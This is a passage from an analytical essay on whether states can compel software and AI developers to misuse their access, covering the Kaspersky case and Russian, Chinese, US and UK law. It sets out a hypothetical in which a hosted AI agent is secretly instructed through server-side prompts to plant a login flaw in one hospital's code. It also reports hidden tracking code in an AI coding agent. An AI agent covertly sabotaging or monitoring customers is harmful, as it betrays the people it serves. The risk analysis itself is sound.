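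Kaspersky then searched its own records and published its *Investigation Report for the September 2014 Equation malware detection incident*. "Equation" is the company's name for a hacking group that some researchers link to the NSA. In 2014 Kaspersky was writing signatures to find the group's tools, and its software detected 37 different files on one computer with an internet address in the Baltimore area. One was a compressed archive, which the software uploaded whole to the company. Inside it an analyst found malware, what looked like the malware's source code, and four Word documents with classification markings. The analyst told Eugene Kaspersky, who had the archive deleted. The company says it kept only the malware and found no sign that the archive ever left its network.

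The investigation also found signs of a possible intruder. On the night of October 4, 2014, the user ran a pirated copy of Microsoft Office that contained a backdoor. Kaspersky infers that he had switched off his antivirus software, which would otherwise have blocked the program. Criminals could buy this backdoor on Russian forums, and someone apparently in China had registered the servers that controlled it. Over about two months, the antivirus software also raised 121 alerts unrelated to Equation. emptywheel's *Kaspersky's Carrot and Stick TAO Compromise Incident Report* (2017) quotes Costin Raiu, who led Kaspersky's research team, calling the state of the machine "a huge disaster". The list of alerts calls for some caution, however, because it includes password-stealing tools and code for exploiting known flaws, which someone who wrote hacking tools for a living might have kept on purpose.

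The two accounts agree that Kaspersky's software copied classified American documents from a private computer to the company, and that a person there read enough of them to notice the markings. The documents were in an archive that contained malware, so normal antivirus behavior can explain the upload. The upload shows that the software could take secret documents, which nobody disputed, but it doesn't by itself show that anyone used the software to look for them.

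The accounts disagree about the year and, more importantly, about whether Russian intelligence got the files. If it did, it could have got them in several ways, and each would show something different about Kaspersky.

| How Russian hackers could have got the files | Would Kaspersky have had to cooperate? | What it would prove |
|---|---|---|
| Someone at Kaspersky passed on the archive, or told them which computer held it | Yes, willingly or under orders | Misuse by the supplier |
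| Russian intelligence intercepted Kaspersky's data on Russian networks | No | That the state could exploit the product whatever the company wanted |
| Russian hackers broke into Kaspersky, as Israel reportedly did | No | That Kaspersky failed to protect what it collected |
| Hackers used the backdoor, or other malware, on the worker's own computer | No | Nothing about Kaspersky |

If the report about Israel is accurate, the backdoor cannot be the whole explanation, because the Israelis saw Russian hackers using Kaspersky's access. The report still would not show whether the company helped them. Kaspersky says it encrypted the files in transit, which makes interception less likely but would not stop an intruder inside its network. The Intercept used intelligence sources and documents to explain how hackers could have obtained the material without the company's knowledge.

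At the hearing, a congressman asked Manfra whether the Israeli finding would be concrete evidence of ties between Kaspersky and the Russian government. She would not judge from press reports but agreed that it would count if intelligence agencies confirmed it. Her answer concedes too much, because a break-in by Russian hackers would be evidence of poor security. It would also make a secret partnership somewhat less likely, since partners have less need to break in.

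The reported search for code names is also hard to interpret. Programmers sometimes leave a project's code name in their software, so an antivirus company might legitimately search for such names when hunting for NSA malware. Searching ordinary documents for "top secret" would be much harder to excuse. Kaspersky says it checked its signature databases for keywords and classification markings and found no signature that looked for known markings. It did find a 2015 signature that included the patterns "secret" and "pass". An analyst had written it to detect spyware that searched for files with those patterns in their names, and the signature looked for the patterns inside the spyware. Kaspersky suggested that a spy watching the analyst's screen could have misunderstood this. That is possible, but the company was guessing at what the Israelis had seen.

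Outsiders can verify little of either account. The Israeli evidence is secret, and Kaspersky deleted the archive. A Moscow company had a decent reason to get rid of stolen American secrets, but the deletion removed something investigators could have examined. Kaspersky used analysts of non-Russian origin working outside Russia for the investigation, although they were still investigating their own employer.

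### The intelligence assessment of September 2023

CTIIC, an office under the US Director of National Intelligence, made a more direct accusation in a one-page public assessment dated September 2023. It said that former Russian intelligence officers at Kaspersky use their positions to "maintain cooperation and share identifying client data" with serving officers. If that is true, the main issue would be misuse by Kaspersky's own people rather than the company's ties, Russia's legal powers or the software's technical access.

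The assessment offers no public support for the claim. It does not name an incident, customer or date, describe the data, or state how confident the analysts were. It also counts Eugene Kaspersky among the former intelligence officers. The Department of Homeland Security was more careful in 2018, writing that he had attended a school overseen by the KGB and worked for the Ministry of Defense. The difference may reflect new information or the loose wording common in one-page summaries.

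The claim still deserves some weight, because intelligence agencies can see things that reporters can't and have good reasons not to explain how. But a reader who accepts it is trusting the agencies, whereas anyone can check the claims about how antivirus software works.

### Germany's warning

In March 2022, less than three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) advised people to replace Kaspersky's antivirus software. It cited doubts about the "reliability of the manufacturer", according to TweakTown's *Anti-virus software used by millions deemed 'national security threat'*. The BSI reasoned that Russia, now at war and threatening the West, might force Kaspersky to attack its customers, or hack the company to attack them. It did not claim to have found a backdoor.

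Kaspersky asked the administrative court in Cologne to stop the warning. The court refused on April 1, and a higher court in Münster upheld the refusal four weeks later. The judges agreed that software with such deep access requires great trust in its maker, and that the war gave the BSI enough reason to doubt Kaspersky. That August the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk and the magazine Der Spiegel reported, based on internal documents, that the BSI had coordinated the warning with the interior ministry and that political considerations had played a part.

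The reporting suggests that the warning was not a purely technical judgment. It weakens the warning's reasoning less, because outsiders could check that reasoning against public facts about the war and antivirus software. The change in February 2022 was in Russia's likely behavior, which a government ministry may be able to judge as well as a cybersecurity agency can.

Within weeks of the German warning, the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecommunications, put Kaspersky on its own list of unacceptable risks. It based the listing on the 2017 directive. The listing was another official action against Kaspersky, but it brought no new evidence.

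### The main criticisms and the replies

Kaspersky's sharpest complaint, in its *Reply Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs' Application for Preliminary Injunction* (2018), was that the department relied "exclusively" on uncorroborated news reports for its claim about the company's ties to the Russian government. It accused the department of expecting the company to prove its innocence by disproving those reports. The department replied that courts let agencies use press reports in national security cases. It also pointed to hundreds of pages of exhibits, the two NCCIC reports and an expert opinion on Russian law. It said it had used news reports only for facts that Kaspersky could easily rebut, and that Kaspersky had not identified any that were wrong. Kaspersky said it had already answered the allegations in its November submission.

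The department's reply is persuasive about the career of a chief operating officer, which the company knows better than any reporter, but not about an alleged private arrangement with the FSB, because no company can document that something never happened. Intelligence officials also relied on press reports. The 2017 memo that a reader reproduced on Schneier's site repeats an accusation that Kaspersky sabotaged its competitors' products, and attributes it to "international media". The reader noted that nothing in the memo indicates that the government had investigated the accusation. The law firm Venable (2018) noted the district judge's remark that the directive had "a considerable administrative record", but she never ruled on whether that record was adequate.

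Critics also called the case speculative. The Internet Governance Project found no evidence in the court record that Kaspersky had cooperated with the Russian government, only concerns about how Russian law might apply. The department hardly disputed this. It answered that its power to issue directives requires "only the possibility of danger", and that some of the risks it acts on "may never mature or take shape". As with the appeals court's standard, how far this justifies a ban depends on how likely the danger is and what would be lost by avoiding it. The Internet Governance Project pointed out that the same reasoning could also count against suppliers in other countries.

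The complaint about secrecy is stronger. The department said the public evidence alone justified the directive, yet it kept mentioning a classified annex and reserved the right to use it later. Kaspersky's lawyers replied that if officials had not relied on the secret material, they should stop hinting that it would settle all doubts. Even Smith, who called the harm from Kaspersky "incalculable", asked the witnesses not to take advantage of "the cover of classified". After the hearing, the department declined to answer several written questions, citing the lawsuit. The appendix with the detailed reasons for the 2024 ban is also confidential.

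Officials who could see the secret evidence about Kaspersky tended to act on it, and some did so before the subject became politically useful. Miller testified that the Department of Defense had decided, apparently years earlier, not to use Kaspersky's products because of intelligence it had received. Manfra said that security-focused agencies and those able to receive classified briefings had largely been removing the software, which left a gap among civilian agencies without that access. This suggests that the secret material contained something, though perhaps only a stronger version of the public argument about access and Russian law.

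Finally, Kaspersky blamed politics for the directive. Its lawyers pointed out that the department cited a 2012 magazine article containing many of the arguments it was still making in 2017. They said the only significant new development they could see that year was the outcry over Russia's interference in the 2016 presidential election, and nobody accused Kaspersky of taking part in that interference. Manfra, however, said she had known of concerns since 2014 and that officials had spent years giving classified briefings to agencies and infrastructure companies. She turned to the directive, a fairly new legal tool, because she "was not satisfied with the progress".

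Both accounts can be true. The outcry probably explains why Congress acted when it did, and why members discussed Facebook posts for so much of a hearing about antivirus software, but it doesn't show that the software was safe. The political pressure is a reason to give less weight to officials' more sweeping statements, such as Smith's claim that the software had given Russia "unlimited access" to customers' data, and more weight to the parts of the case that outsiders can check.

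### When missing proof should lower suspicion

The lack of public proof that Russia has misused Kaspersky's software is more reassuring the more likely it is that misuse would have been exposed. Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst initially puts the chance of misuse at 20 percent. If misuse would have had an 80 percent chance of becoming public by now, the lack of proof should lower the estimate to about 5 percent. If that chance was only 10 percent, the estimate should fall only to about 18 percent. With a starting probability *p* and a chance *d* that misuse would have become public, the new estimate is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*). Two reasonable people can therefore draw different conclusions from the same lack of proof.

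Some forms of misuse would probably have been discovered. Kaspersky notes that competitors and independent researchers regularly analyze its signatures, so a signature that searched millions of computers for secret documents would have been risky to send out. A damaging update sent to every customer would be even harder to miss. Years of scrutiny without such a discovery are good evidence that Kaspersky did not do these things on a large scale. The US government also had strong reasons to publish a clear case of misuse if it could, since it spent years trying to persuade companies and the public to drop the software.

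Other forms of misuse would leave little evidence. Kaspersky could send a special signature to a handful of computers, and researchers elsewhere might never see it. An employee in Moscow who copied customer records from the company's own servers, as CTIIC alleges, would leave no trace on the customers' machines, nor would one who told an intelligence officer which agencies ran outdated software. A government that learned of such a case by hacking Kaspersky would have to reveal the hack to prove it. One would therefore expect little public evidence of these forms of misuse whether or not they had occurred.

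Anyone who accuses Kaspersky's managers of spying needs proof, and the public record does not contain it. But a customer deciding whether to keep the software is concerned with what might happen while it stays installed, and even a company with a clean record could later receive a state order it cannot refuse.

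## What it means for a state to compel a developer

Legal compulsion is a state's use of law to make a developer act, whether or not the developer wishes to. If a government orders an antivirus company to hand over a customer's files, and the company's managers face penalties for refusing, the government has compelled the company. If the same government's hackers break in and take the files, the customer loses just as much, but the government hasn't compelled the company. Studying a country's laws therefore helps to estimate the risk of an order, but hardly helps with the risk of a break-in.

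The case against Kaspersky combined several of these routes. Jeanette Manfra's memo recommending the 2017 directive, quoted in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2018), listed five things the FSB could do under Russian law. It could compel companies to assist it, place officers inside them with their consent, require them to include hardware or software it needed, make business licenses depend on cooperation, and intercept traffic on Russian networks. Only the requirements to assist the FSB and to include hardware or software would legally compel Kaspersky itself.

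### Other ways to use a developer's access

A state that owns a company can appoint its directors and doesn't need a law to make it cooperate. Share registers and company filings usually show who owns a company. Kaspersky's majority owner is its founder, so the Russian state does not control it as a shareholder. However, a privately owned company must still obey the law.

Informal pressure depends on what a state can grant or withhold. CNA (2025), an American research organization, describes a Russian cyber industry with plenty of real competition, where the state can still coerce any one company and also steers companies with incentives and procurement contracts. Because this kind of pressure isn't written into statutes, better evidence would be how much a company depends on state licenses and contracts, and what happened to other companies that refused the state's informal requests.

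Voluntary help can be hard to tell from obedience, even when joint projects and correspondence provide evidence of it. The Los Angeles Times' *Court document points to Kaspersky Lab’s cooperation with Russia’s security service* (2017) reported that Kaspersky let an FSB agent into its Moscow office to supervise an operation against Lurk, a criminal hacking group. Andrei Soldatov, who studies Russian surveillance, said this made the company's experts "look like assets rather than experts". Kaspersky replied that a court had approved the task and that its expert did the work because the law required it. Both accounts could be accurate, since the court's approval doesn't show whether Kaspersky would have helped without it.

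A security service can also recruit an employee without telling the managers. Russia's law on the FSB lets the service set up confidential cooperation with individuals who consent to it (translated in the Venice Commission's *Federal Law on Federal Security Service Russia 1995*, 2012). Investigators would look for signs of this in access logs and staff records. After reports that Russian hackers had used Kaspersky's software to search for American secrets, some speculated that the FSB had given the search terms to a mole inside the company. According to The Intercept (2017), the reports did not explain how the Israelis knew that government hackers, and not Kaspersky's employees, were running the searches, a detail that would have helped show which route Russia had used.

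Interception requires help from a company other than the developer. Russia's surveillance system, SORM, consists of monitoring equipment that telecom companies and internet providers must install, according to the threat intelligence company Recorded Future (2025). An antivirus company whose data crosses those networks may never learn that the data was intercepted. The useful evidence is technical, such as the route the data takes and how well the company encrypts it. A state can also hack the company without its cooperation, and the evidence for that is the usual traces of an intrusion.

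Interception is less useful against hosted AI agents, because encryption protects much of the traffic between a customer and the supplier. A recruited employee could do more, by editing the instructions that the supplier's server adds to each request.

### Questions to ask of a law

Two countries may both have laws that "require cooperation" and still expose customers to very different risks. Six questions bring out most of the differences:

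- **Who can receive an order?** Some duties fall on every company, others only on telecom companies or messaging services.
- **What can the order demand?** It might cover stored data, the collection of new data, a change to the product, or the withholding of service. A company that must hand over existing records does not necessarily have to write new code.
- **Does a court review it?** Review before the order takes effect protects customers more than review afterwards, and both depend on how willing judges are to refuse.
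- **Is it secret?** A customer who cannot learn of an order cannot challenge it or stop using the product.
- **What does refusal cost?** A small fine is bearable, but losing a license or going to prison may not be.
- **Does it reach foreign subsidiaries?** If engineers at headquarters can already get into the foreign subsidiary's systems, a government may only need to give orders at home.

### Russian law and the Maggs report

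The Department of Homeland Security asked Peter Maggs, a law professor at the University of Illinois, to report on Russian law. His report, dated December 2, 2017, dealt mainly with three statutes. Law 40-FZ governs the FSB. Law 144-FZ governs "operational-investigative activity", which includes surveillance and covert inquiries. Law 149-FZ regulates information and the internet.

According to the Department of Commerce, Maggs concluded that companies like Kaspersky must assist the FSB under 40-FZ. Under 144-FZ, they may also have to install equipment supplied by the FSB for obtaining information stored on computers. The Internet Governance Project quotes his most contested conclusion, that Kaspersky is an "organizer of dissemination of information on the Internet" under 149-FZ. Such organizers must keep data about users' messages on servers in Russia and give it to the authorities. Since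 July 2018, this requirement has also covered the messages' content. In court, the U.S. Department of Homeland Security described these powers as "virtually unbounded authority" to demand information from the company's Russian servers and intercept its traffic with American customers.

Kaspersky's lawyers disputed the report in their *Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiffs’ Application for Preliminary Injunction* (2018). They complained that the department had produced the report only with its final decision, that the "organizer" label was wrong, and that the report's author, Maggs, had never practiced law in Russia. Kaspersky says in its *Principles of cooperation with law enforcement agencies, commercial and public entities* that the laws behind SORM do not apply to it either.

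The company later asked Kaj Hober, a specialist in Russian law at Uppsala University in Sweden, to review the Maggs report. Hober's account of his career lists Swedish and American law firms but no admission to the Russian bar, so Kaspersky's objection to Maggs may count against its own expert too. *Report of Prof Dr Kaj Hober*, which he signed in January 2019, supports the company's position on several points. Hober thought Kaspersky was not an "organizer" under 149-FZ, because it does not carry messages between internet users. He found nothing in Article 8 of 144-FZ that obliges private companies to install FSB equipment. He also thought the duties that 40-FZ places on communications providers did not apply to Kaspersky, because it is not one.

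Hober agreed with Maggs, however, on the broadest duty. He wrote that under Article 15 of 40-FZ, private enterprises, Russian and foreign, "have an obligation to assist" the FSB if asked, under the conditions the law sets. Kaspersky nevertheless contradicted its own chosen expert when it summarized his findings on its website, saying that the FSB may ask it to cooperate, "but the company is not obliged to do so". The summary may rest on Hober's remark that Article 13 gives the FSB a right to receive information without obliging anyone to provide it, but that remark doesn't cancel the duty to assist in Article 15. Kaspersky did not dispute that duty in 2024.

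The FSB can require any company operating in Russia to help it, but it is less clear what kinds of help it can demand. Hober stressed that requests must fall within the FSB's legal powers, but those powers are wide. Article 12 of 40-FZ makes it the FSB's duty to obtain intelligence that enhances Russia's "economic, scientific/technical and defence capacity", which could cover a request for a foreign manufacturer's designs. These provisions most readily support requests for stored data. A request to collect new data or alter a product would rest on the general duty to assist, because Hober reads the more specific rules about adding equipment as applying only to communications providers.

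Russian law provides for court review. Under Article 9 of 40-FZ, the FSB needs a judge's ruling before it intercepts communications for counterintelligence, and a ruling normally lasts no more than 180 days. In urgent cases, the FSB can start without a ruling if it notifies a judge within 24 hours, but it must stop if it doesn't obtain one within 48 hours. The Telecommunications Industry Dialogue's *Provision of Real-time Lawful Interception Assistance* (2015) describes a similar requirement for court permission under 144-FZ. Maggs thought the FSB would not need a court order to use SORM on Kaspersky's data transmissions, which seems to conflict with these provisions unless they don't protect that traffic.

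Article 9 covers counterintelligence measures that restrict "the constitutional rights of citizens". Spying on a company in Ohio is foreign intelligence, which Article 11 covers. That article leaves the procedures to a separate law and to regulations, and does not itself require a judge's approval. Judicial control has been weak even inside Russia. *Roman Zakharov v. Russia*, a 2015 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, describes the same 24-hour and 48-hour limits in 144-FZ, but the court ruled that Russian law did not adequately protect people from abuse, partly because the security services could tap networks directly without showing the operator a court order.

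Secrecy weakens review further. The FSB keeps the judge's ruling and the supporting material in its own files. Prosecutors see these records if they check a citizen's complaint, but a foreign customer who doesn't know about the surveillance has no reason to complain.

The consequences of refusing depend largely on where a company's people and business are. The messaging service Telegram refused to give the FSB its encryption keys and lost in Russia's Supreme Court in March 2018. Russia blocked the service the next month and lifted the block in 2020. Telegram survived because most of its users and staff were elsewhere. Kaspersky develops much of its software in Russia and needs FSB licenses, so it could hardly refuse in the same way. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Biden Administration Considers Imposing Sanctions on Kaspersky Labs*, warned that pressure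 on companies to assist the FSB "may increase in a time of war".

Kaspersky has said that in its first 20 years no law enforcement agency asked it for users' data. It has also said that no government asked it for a backdoor and that it would refuse such a request. A company under a secret order might have to make the same statements.

Moving data abroad, as Kaspersky did with its Swiss servers, puts it outside the reach of a Russian search warrant. The move protects the data much less if employees in Russia keep technical access to it, because the FSB can give those employees orders.

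### Chinese law and the dispute over Article 7

People who distrust Chinese technology usually cite China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires organizations and citizens to "support, cooperate with, and collaborate in" national intelligence work, "in accordance with the law". Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to ask them for the "necessary support, assistance and cooperation". Neither article explicitly limits the kinds of company or help it covers.

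On the broad reading, the agencies can demand anything from anyone. An opinion piece, The Cipher Brief's *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), says Article 7 makes cooperation a requirement "for all Chinese everywhere". An unsigned explainer, Are We Screwed's *China's National Intelligence Law*, adds that companies have no right to refuse, but cites no provision for this. The version of Article 7 in its heading also omits the words "in accordance with the law", though its full quotation of the article includes them. Much of the legal dispute is about those words.

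Jeremy Daum, a scholar of Chinese law at Yale, is among those who think foreign commentators have read too much into Article 7. On the narrower reading, the article declares a general civic duty, as many Chinese statutes do, and an agency that wants something specific needs another provision that lets it demand it. The same law requires intelligence work to respect the rights of individuals and organizations. It punishes people who obstruct that work, with up to 15 days' detention in lesser cases, but sets no separate penalty for declining to help. The Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, working for the telecom equipment maker Huawei, made a similar argument to American regulators in 2018, saying that no Chinese law allowed the authorities to order a manufacturer to plant backdoors.

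The narrower reading fits the text better, because the broad one makes the phrase "in accordance with the law" redundant. But even under the narrower reading, an agency may already have the specific power it needs. Lawfare points out that the law's more specific powers, such as entering restricted premises, examining records and requisitioning communications equipment, largely repeated powers in earlier statutes, notably the Counterespionage Law. Cybersecurity legislation also requires network operators to give the police and state security agencies "technical support and assistance", which could be read broadly.

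Later regulations can broaden vague wording further. The Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* gives the example of Article 11, which concerns people and institutions that harm national security. Regulations issued in December 2017 under the Counterespionage Law suggest that this category includes people who spread distorted facts, and not only terrorists, spies and dissidents, as the article might be read to mean.

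Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, criticized the Zhong Lun opinion for its whole approach. He thought the useful question was whether anything in the Chinese system would stop the government from making Huawei do what it wanted, and that analyzing statutes could not answer it. Daum, who doubts the broad reading, also thinks the exact wording of the law matters little if the security services are determined to use a company. A customer can therefore accept the narrower reading and still worry about what a Chinese supplier would do under pressure.

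China's Data Security Law of 2021 is more precise and covers less. It requires organizations to cooperate when police or state security agencies need data for national security or a criminal investigation. The agencies must follow "strict" approval procedures, but the law does not require a court order. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 500,000 yuan (about $70,000). A large AI developer could easily afford this, so the fine alone would not deter it from refusing. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center (2023), a US intelligence office, warns that China's national security laws may also compel Chinese employees of American companies in China to assist its intelligence services.

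China's 2021 rules on software vulnerabilities apply without any individual order. The maker of a network product in China must report a flaw in it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of it. The rules also restrict sharing details of an unpublished flaw with foreigners other than the product's maker. In a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how flaw reports pass from the ministry to bodies that work with China's main civilian intelligence agency.

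Of the misuses that worried American officials, these rules come closest to requiring developers to reveal customers' weaknesses to others. A Chinese developer that found a flaw in its own agent software would have to tell the ministry before many customers had installed a fix. But the duty to report covers the maker's own products. If the agent found a flaw in a customer's code, the rules would encourage the developer to report it but not clearly require it.

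### A secret order about one customer

Suppose a German hospital uses a hosted agent to maintain the software that holds its patient records. The security service in the developer's home country wants access to those records, so it secretly orders the developer to make the agent leave a small flaw in the code that checks who may log in, for this hospital alone.

The developer could plant the flaw by adding a few lines to the instructions its server attaches to the hospital's requests. The hospital wouldn't have to install anything, and researchers who tested the agent through their own accounts would see nothing unusual. The closest comparison in the Kaspersky case is the Department of Commerce's warning that Russia could have updates withheld from "certain customers". Planting a flaw goes further than withholding an update, because the developer has to sabotage the customer's work.

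| Law | Closest basis for the order | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Russia: 40-FZ | The general duty to assist the FSB, whose tasks include gathering foreign intelligence | A specific power to order a changed product from a company that is not a communications provider |
| Russia: 144-FZ | Installing FSB equipment to obtain stored information, on Maggs's reading | Any clear power to weaken a customer's system; Hober finds no duty to install equipment in Article 8 |
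| China: National Intelligence Law | The duty to support intelligence work and the agencies' power to ask for "necessary" help | On the narrower reading, a separate law that authorizes this particular demand |
| China: Data Security Law | The duty to hand over data | Any power over how a product behaves; it could cover copies of the records held by the developer |
| China: 2021 vulnerability rules | The duty to report flaws | Any power to create one; makers must also fix the flaws they learn of |

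None of these laws clearly authorizes the order. In Russia, the best argument for it would be the general duty in 40-FZ. Another would be that a hosted agent counts as an "organizer" under 149-FZ. That is more plausible for agents than it was for antivirus software, because agents constantly receive and process messages. But Hober's definition requires messages *between* users, and a person giving instructions to a model may not qualify. Even if the agent did count as an organizer, the resulting duties would mostly help the state obtain the hospital's messages, and would not obviously require the developer to write harmful code.

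In China, the order would rest on the broad reading of Articles 7 and 14, and perhaps on the duty to give technical support. A developer could object that Chinese law bans suppliers from putting malicious programs in their products, an argument Zhong Lun also made for Huawei. The two duties would then conflict, and the security service would strongly influence which one prevailed.

The missing authority would help the hospital only if the developer's lawyers noticed it, its managers were willing to contest the order, and some court or official was prepared to rule against the security service. The hospital would not know about the order, so it could neither contest the order itself nor use the right that Hober finds in 144-FZ to complain to prosecutors and courts.

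A reluctant developer can use unclear legal authority to resist a demand. Its lawyers can ask for the demand in writing, and its managers can insist on knowing which article authorizes it. Officials who know they are overstepping may instead recruit an employee or ask for stored data, which is easier to justify. These obstacles probably prevent some demands, especially routine ones for unimportant targets. They would protect the hospital least if the service badly wanted its records, or if the developer depended on the state for licenses, contracts or the safety of its staff.

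An organization judging this risk would learn more from what happened to companies that refused than from rereading Article 7 or Article 15. If a developer had refused a security service, won in court and kept its business at home, uncertainty about the state's legal authority would be a good reason to worry less. Telegram's experience in Russia suggests that this uncertainty gives developers little protection.

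## Whether the argument applies to developers in every country

Other states besides Russia and China can give a software company orders. According to the reciprocity objection, if deep access to customers' machines and exposure to a government's orders are together enough to exclude a supplier, every foreign supplier would have to be excluded, including American ones. A ministry in Brazil or India would have to remove CrowdStrike's Falcon and Microsoft's Defender for the same reasons that led American agencies to remove Kaspersky's antivirus.

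In 2018, while Kaspersky's dispute with the US government was before the courts, the Internet Governance Project objected that Homeland Security's warning about broad access and high privileges "could be applied to any anti-virus service". If other governments adopted the same standard, they could ban American software, and each ban could provoke another until information services split along national lines. This objection answers only part of the case against Kaspersky, since the department also relied on the company's ties to the Russian state and on Russian law. The objection is stronger if American suppliers have comparable ties and legal duties.

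Someone who accepts the objection can either exclude every foreign supplier or find something besides access and legal exposure that sets Russia apart, such as hostile intent, which was already a premise of the American argument. Choosing between these responses requires knowing what other governments can order and what they have done.

### What American law can require

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows the government to collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States for intelligence purposes. Officials send a secret directive to an American provider, which must give them the assistance they need. A special court reviews the general procedures each year but does not approve individual targets, of whom there were roughly 290,000 in 2024. That year, Congress extended the duty to assist to many more companies with access to equipment that carries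 or stores communications. The duty would very probably cover a supplier whose hosted agent reads customers' mail.

The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American providers to produce data under their control, even if they store it abroad, when they receive a valid warrant or other legal demand in a criminal investigation. A European company that stores its files in Frankfurt with an American supplier is therefore in a similar position to the American customers whose data Kaspersky moved to Switzerland.

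Both laws mainly give the state copies of data. In 2016 the US government tried to go further under the All Writs Act, a 1789 statute that lets federal courts issue the orders they need to do their work. A magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to help the FBI open an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers. The phone might erase its data after ten wrong passcodes, so the order required Apple to write a version of its operating system without that protection and load it onto that one phone.

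Apple refused publicly, arguing that the tool would endanger its other customers. A magistrate judge in New York ruled in a separate case that the act gave the government no such power. The Justice Department dropped the California case in March 2016 after someone else found a way into the phone, so no higher court has decided whether the government can use the act to make a developer weaken its own product.

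### Britain's notice to Apple

British law explicitly lets a minister require a telecommunications operator to stay able to help with warrants, by giving it a "technical capability notice" under section 253 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*. The minister must consider the notice necessary and proportionate, and a Judicial Commissioner must approve it. A notice can require a company to remove encryption the company has applied, and it can bind companies outside the United Kingdom. Notices can also support warrants for "equipment interference", the official term for hacking, so the help can go beyond handing over copies of data.

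Apple's dispute with Britain concerns Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that keeps the keys to a user's iCloud backups only on the user's devices. Apple withdrew the setting from British users in February 2025. It did not explain why, and The Record noted that it could not legally have done so if a government notice was the cause. A court filing later showed that the notice would have given Britain access to the data of iCloud customers worldwide, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*. The government reportedly withdrew that notice and issued a second one, which observers believe covers only British users.

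On November 19, 2026, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears such cases, confirmed that Apple had received a notice. Its ruling in *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026) rejected the government's claim that confirming this would damage national security. The judges inferred that officials had authorized the briefings behind several press reports, as *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) explains. They have not decided whether the notice is lawful, and its contents remain secret. The parties are aiming for a hearing on that question in the first half of 2027. Until then, new British users cannot turn the setting on, and existing users will have to turn it off by a date that Apple has not announced.

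A customer who checks only the laws of a developer's home country can miss an important risk, because any government that can fine a developer, arrest its staff or close a large market to it has some power over it. For example, the British government issued an order to Apple, an American company. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) quotes the government's position that Apple has helped investigators for years and must simply "maintain the ability to do so". President Trump compared the British demand to "something that you hear about with China".

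### Which misuses these powers reach

The table shows which of the four misuses from Kaspersky's case each power makes possible. The last row covers US export controls, which the US government used against an AI developer in June 2026.

| Power | Copying data out | Altering systems | Revealing weaknesses | Withholding service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 702 | Yes, its main purpose | Unclear; the duty to assist is broad, but no public order has gone this far | Only if the collected data describes them | No |
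| CLOUD Act | Yes, including data stored abroad | No | Only if the records describe them | No |
| All Writs Act, as used in 2016 | Yes, in support of a warrant | Attempted for one phone; higher courts never ruled | Untested | Untested |
| British capability notice | Yes, with a warrant | Yes, at least by removing encryption or helping with official hacking | Only if the data describes them | Not its purpose, though Apple withdrew a security feature |
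| US export controls | No | No | No | Yes |

American and British law together can directly compel three of the four misuses, but neither country has an equivalent of China's rule that companies report software flaws to a ministry. Companies can still volunteer this information. Bloomberg reported in 2013 that Microsoft told American intelligence agencies about flaws in its products before it released fixes. This would have exposed a foreign customer as much as a legally required disclosure.

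None of these powers clearly allows a government to have an agent plant a flaw in the German hospital's login system, and neither does Russian or Chinese law. The American government could more easily demand the hospital's files if they contained foreign intelligence and the agent had sent them to an American supplier.

### China's action against American software

In January 2026, Chinese authorities told domestic companies to stop using security software from about a dozen American and Israeli firms, according to a Reuters report published in The Times of Israel as *Beijing tells local firms to stop using US, Israeli cybersecurity software*. The reasoning was much like that in the Kaspersky orders, since officials feared that the products could collect confidential information and send it abroad. Lee (2026), in *China bans cybersecurity products from top US, Israeli firms*, reported that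 the directive told organizations to switch to domestic products by the middle of the year. The directive also accused the foreign companies of ties to intelligence agencies, without giving evidence.

The list included Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike and McAfee. CrowdStrike and three other listed companies said they did not sell in China, so parts of the ban may have had little effect. China later opened a cybersecurity review of Palo Alto's products, but the company said it could still serve customers there, according to eSecurity Planet's *China Opens Cybersecurity Review of Palo Alto Networks Products*.

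The Chinese directive used two of Elaine Duke's grounds for the 2017 order against Kaspersky: data sent abroad and ties to intelligence agencies. The claim about ties had a basis. Analysts told Reuters that cybersecurity companies often employ intelligence veterans and work closely with their countries' defense establishments. They also mentioned the software's sweeping access to customers' networks, another of Duke's grounds. But Beijing had long wanted to replace Western technology, so the security argument also served an industrial policy. The bans are consistent with the Internet Governance Project's prediction, but they do not show that the Kaspersky orders caused them.

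Six months later, China complained about an American AI agent, with better evidence. On July 8, 2026, a vulnerability database affiliated with the industry ministry warned of a "security backdoor" in Claude Code. According to CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026), the database's operators said the program could send users' locations and identifiers to Anthropic's servers without consent. Anthropic had confirmed the previous week that it had hidden location-tracking code in the program. The company wanted to stop illicit "distillation", in which a competitor trains a model on another model's output, according to Chow's *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks* (2026). In response to the warning, Anthropic said that people in China were not supposed to be using the product.

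Anthropic's motive was commercial, and neither side suggested that the US government had ordered the tracking. But the episode showed that an American developer could add hidden monitoring to an agent on its customers' machines. The Chinese notice also had a narrower remedy than the January directive. It named the affected versions, 2.1.91 to 2.1.196, and let users upgrade to one without the code. A developer can resolve a complaint about a specific behavior by removing it, but Palo Alto could not change what a Chinese regulator had called its "US-Western intelligence background".

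*China and the US now warn against each other's AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two US House committees were investigating the reverse risk in the same week. They were looking into American companies that build on Chinese models, and had written to Cursor and Airbnb.

### European dependence on American suppliers

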